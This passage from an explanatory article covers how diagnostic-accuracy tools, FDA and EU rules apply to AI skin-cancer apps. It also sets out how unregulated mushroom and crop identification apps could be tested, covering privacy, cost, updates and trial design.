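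Reviewers use a different set of tools, called QUADAS, to judge how far bias may have distorted a study's results. Freeman and colleagues used the second version and rated only two of the nine skin-app studies at low risk of bias in patient selection. *Quadas-3*, by Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, introduced the third version in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now have to define the ideal trial before they judge the real ones. Freeman and colleagues had already done so in 2020, and none of the nine studies came close to their ideal. In that ideal study, people would use the app on their own phones to check lesions that worried them, and the researchers would verify every lesion and report every failed image.

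In *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI*, Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues (2024) planned to finish QUADAS-AI, the AI version of QUADAS, by the end of 2024, but a 2026 review, *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies*, still lists it as in development. Nobody has to use any of these tools to evaluate a mushroom or crop app, although most of the items would apply with "specimen" in place of "patient".

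### Skin apps under US and EU rules

The US FDA requires much of this test sequence, but only for certain devices that doctors use. In March 2026 it moved two kinds of skin-cancer device from its strictest class to the middle one. One kind analyses light from the lesion and the other measures its electrical properties. The Federal Register order requires representative users, such as dermatologists, to choose the test lesions, and requires manufacturers to justify their reference standard and their range of look-alikes. The device must detect at least 90% of lesions likely to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure. Manufacturers must also monitor performance after release, unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence is sufficient.

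Most members of the advisory panel thought too little was known about real-world performance to set such requirements. The FDA disagreed, partly because a trained doctor uses the device only as an additional source of information. That argument doesn't apply to a consumer app, whose user has no other expert opinion. When it published the order, the FDA had not authorised any phone or web app for laypeople to assess skin lesions. Even DermaSensor, a handheld device the agency cleared for use outside dermatology, is for primary care doctors, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears handheld, AI-powered optical probe to evaluate lesions for skin cancer*.

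Tests by Memorial Sloan Kettering and by Shah and Agarwal showed that consumers can get such apps anyway. US authorities have sometimes acted after the apps became available. Freeman and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission fined the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective for deceptively claiming that the apps could accurately analyse melanoma risk.

Companies can sell skin apps to the public in the European Union if the apps carry a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Under the old rules, apps were in the lowest risk class, and manufacturers could apply the mark without an independent inspection. The current regulation took effect in 2021, and its Rule 11 leaves virtually no medical software in the lowest class, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. An independent organisation, or notified body, therefore has to assess almost all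 of it. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers of existing devices have until 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the risk class.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Rule 11. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects some software to move to a lower class, where it would no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the change as modest, because almost all medical software would stay above the lowest class. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the Commission wants to avoid strict classes for software that has little effect on patients. Skin-cancer apps will probably still need independent assessment, because missing a melanoma can seriously affect a patient.

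The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. The proposal would also limit how far the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to medical devices. Several governments support this limit because it would put AI-based devices under one set of rules.

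In June 2026, HospiMedica International's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* reported that Skin Analytics had obtained a CE mark in the strictest European class for DERM Zero, skin cancer software that works on an ordinary phone. Patients get it through a healthcare provider, for example in a pharmacy, so the mark doesn't show how well the software would work for someone using it alone at home.

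### Mushroom and crop apps

These rules don't cover foraging and crop apps, which have no medical purpose, and neither the EU nor the US has a comparable check before release. A developer can release an app that identifies mushrooms as edible without showing anyone test results. Regulators assess pesticides before farmers may buy them, but they don't assess the apps farmers use to choose a pesticide.

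The French health ministry refused to vet mushroom apps because that would give them official credit. In its February 2022 reply to Ledoux, it justified the refusal by saying that no algorithmic system for recognising living things is absolutely safe, and it advised foragers with any doubt to show their harvest to a pharmacist.

The ministry's worry is reasonable, because an official seal could make people trust the answers more. If approval doubled the share of people who act on an app's answers, the rate of dangerous errors would have to halve to keep the number of injuries the same. But nothing meets a standard of absolute safety. Even a pharmacist's check didn't prevent some of the French poisonings, and the FDA accepts skin devices that miss one dangerous lesion in ten.

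A government could also publish test results without approving any app. Claypool proposes that companies measure error rates before release, disclose them to users and accept liability for the harm their products cause. A table showing that an app labelled one death cap in ten as edible would not give that app official credibility. An app that did very well would probably advertise its result, so some of the ministry's concern would remain. But foragers already choose apps by star ratings and untested accuracy claims.

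### Objections to the tests

Publishing users' photographs can expose their bodies, homes and movements. For the SCIN dataset, Google had staff black out faces and tattoos, deleted the image files' metadata, and grouped ages into ten-year bands. The dataset's licence forbids attempts to identify contributors. Deleting the location from mushroom photographs would remove a clue that the app uses, so researchers could keep only the region and the month. An independent auditor could also test the app on the company's own computers. No photographs would leave the company, but other researchers couldn't check the result.

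Small developers will object to the cost of testing. Collecting and identifying the specimens is probably the most expensive part, but researchers need to do it only once for all apps. If they photograph each mushroom from several angles and record where it grew, they could test 12 apps for little more than the cost of testing one. Public funding would make sense for this shared collection, since no company has much reason to pay for its competitors' tests.

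Frequent updates are a harder problem. Freeman and colleagues point out that a result for one version of an app may not apply to the version people can download, and the studies they reviewed didn't identify the algorithm version. The FDA addresses this by reviewing significant changes to a device's algorithm. Such review is easier for the two devices behind its March order, which have fixed algorithms, than it would be for a chatbot that changes every few weeks.

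After each update, researchers can retest the app on a secret set of photographs in a few hours and compare the results species by species, because average accuracy can rise while the app gets worse at recognising death caps. They would need a new user trial only if the update changed how the app presents its answers. The secret set needs fresh photographs each season, or developers will gradually tune their apps to it.

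No ethics committee would let researchers watch people eat mushrooms that an app had misidentified, but a trial can stop at the decision to eat. Two groups, one with the app and one without, put the mushrooms they would eat in a basket, and an expert keeps them at the end. Participants may be less careful knowing that an expert will step in, which would inflate the number of poisonous mushrooms they choose. Because this affects both groups, the comparison between them should be more reliable than either group's number alone.
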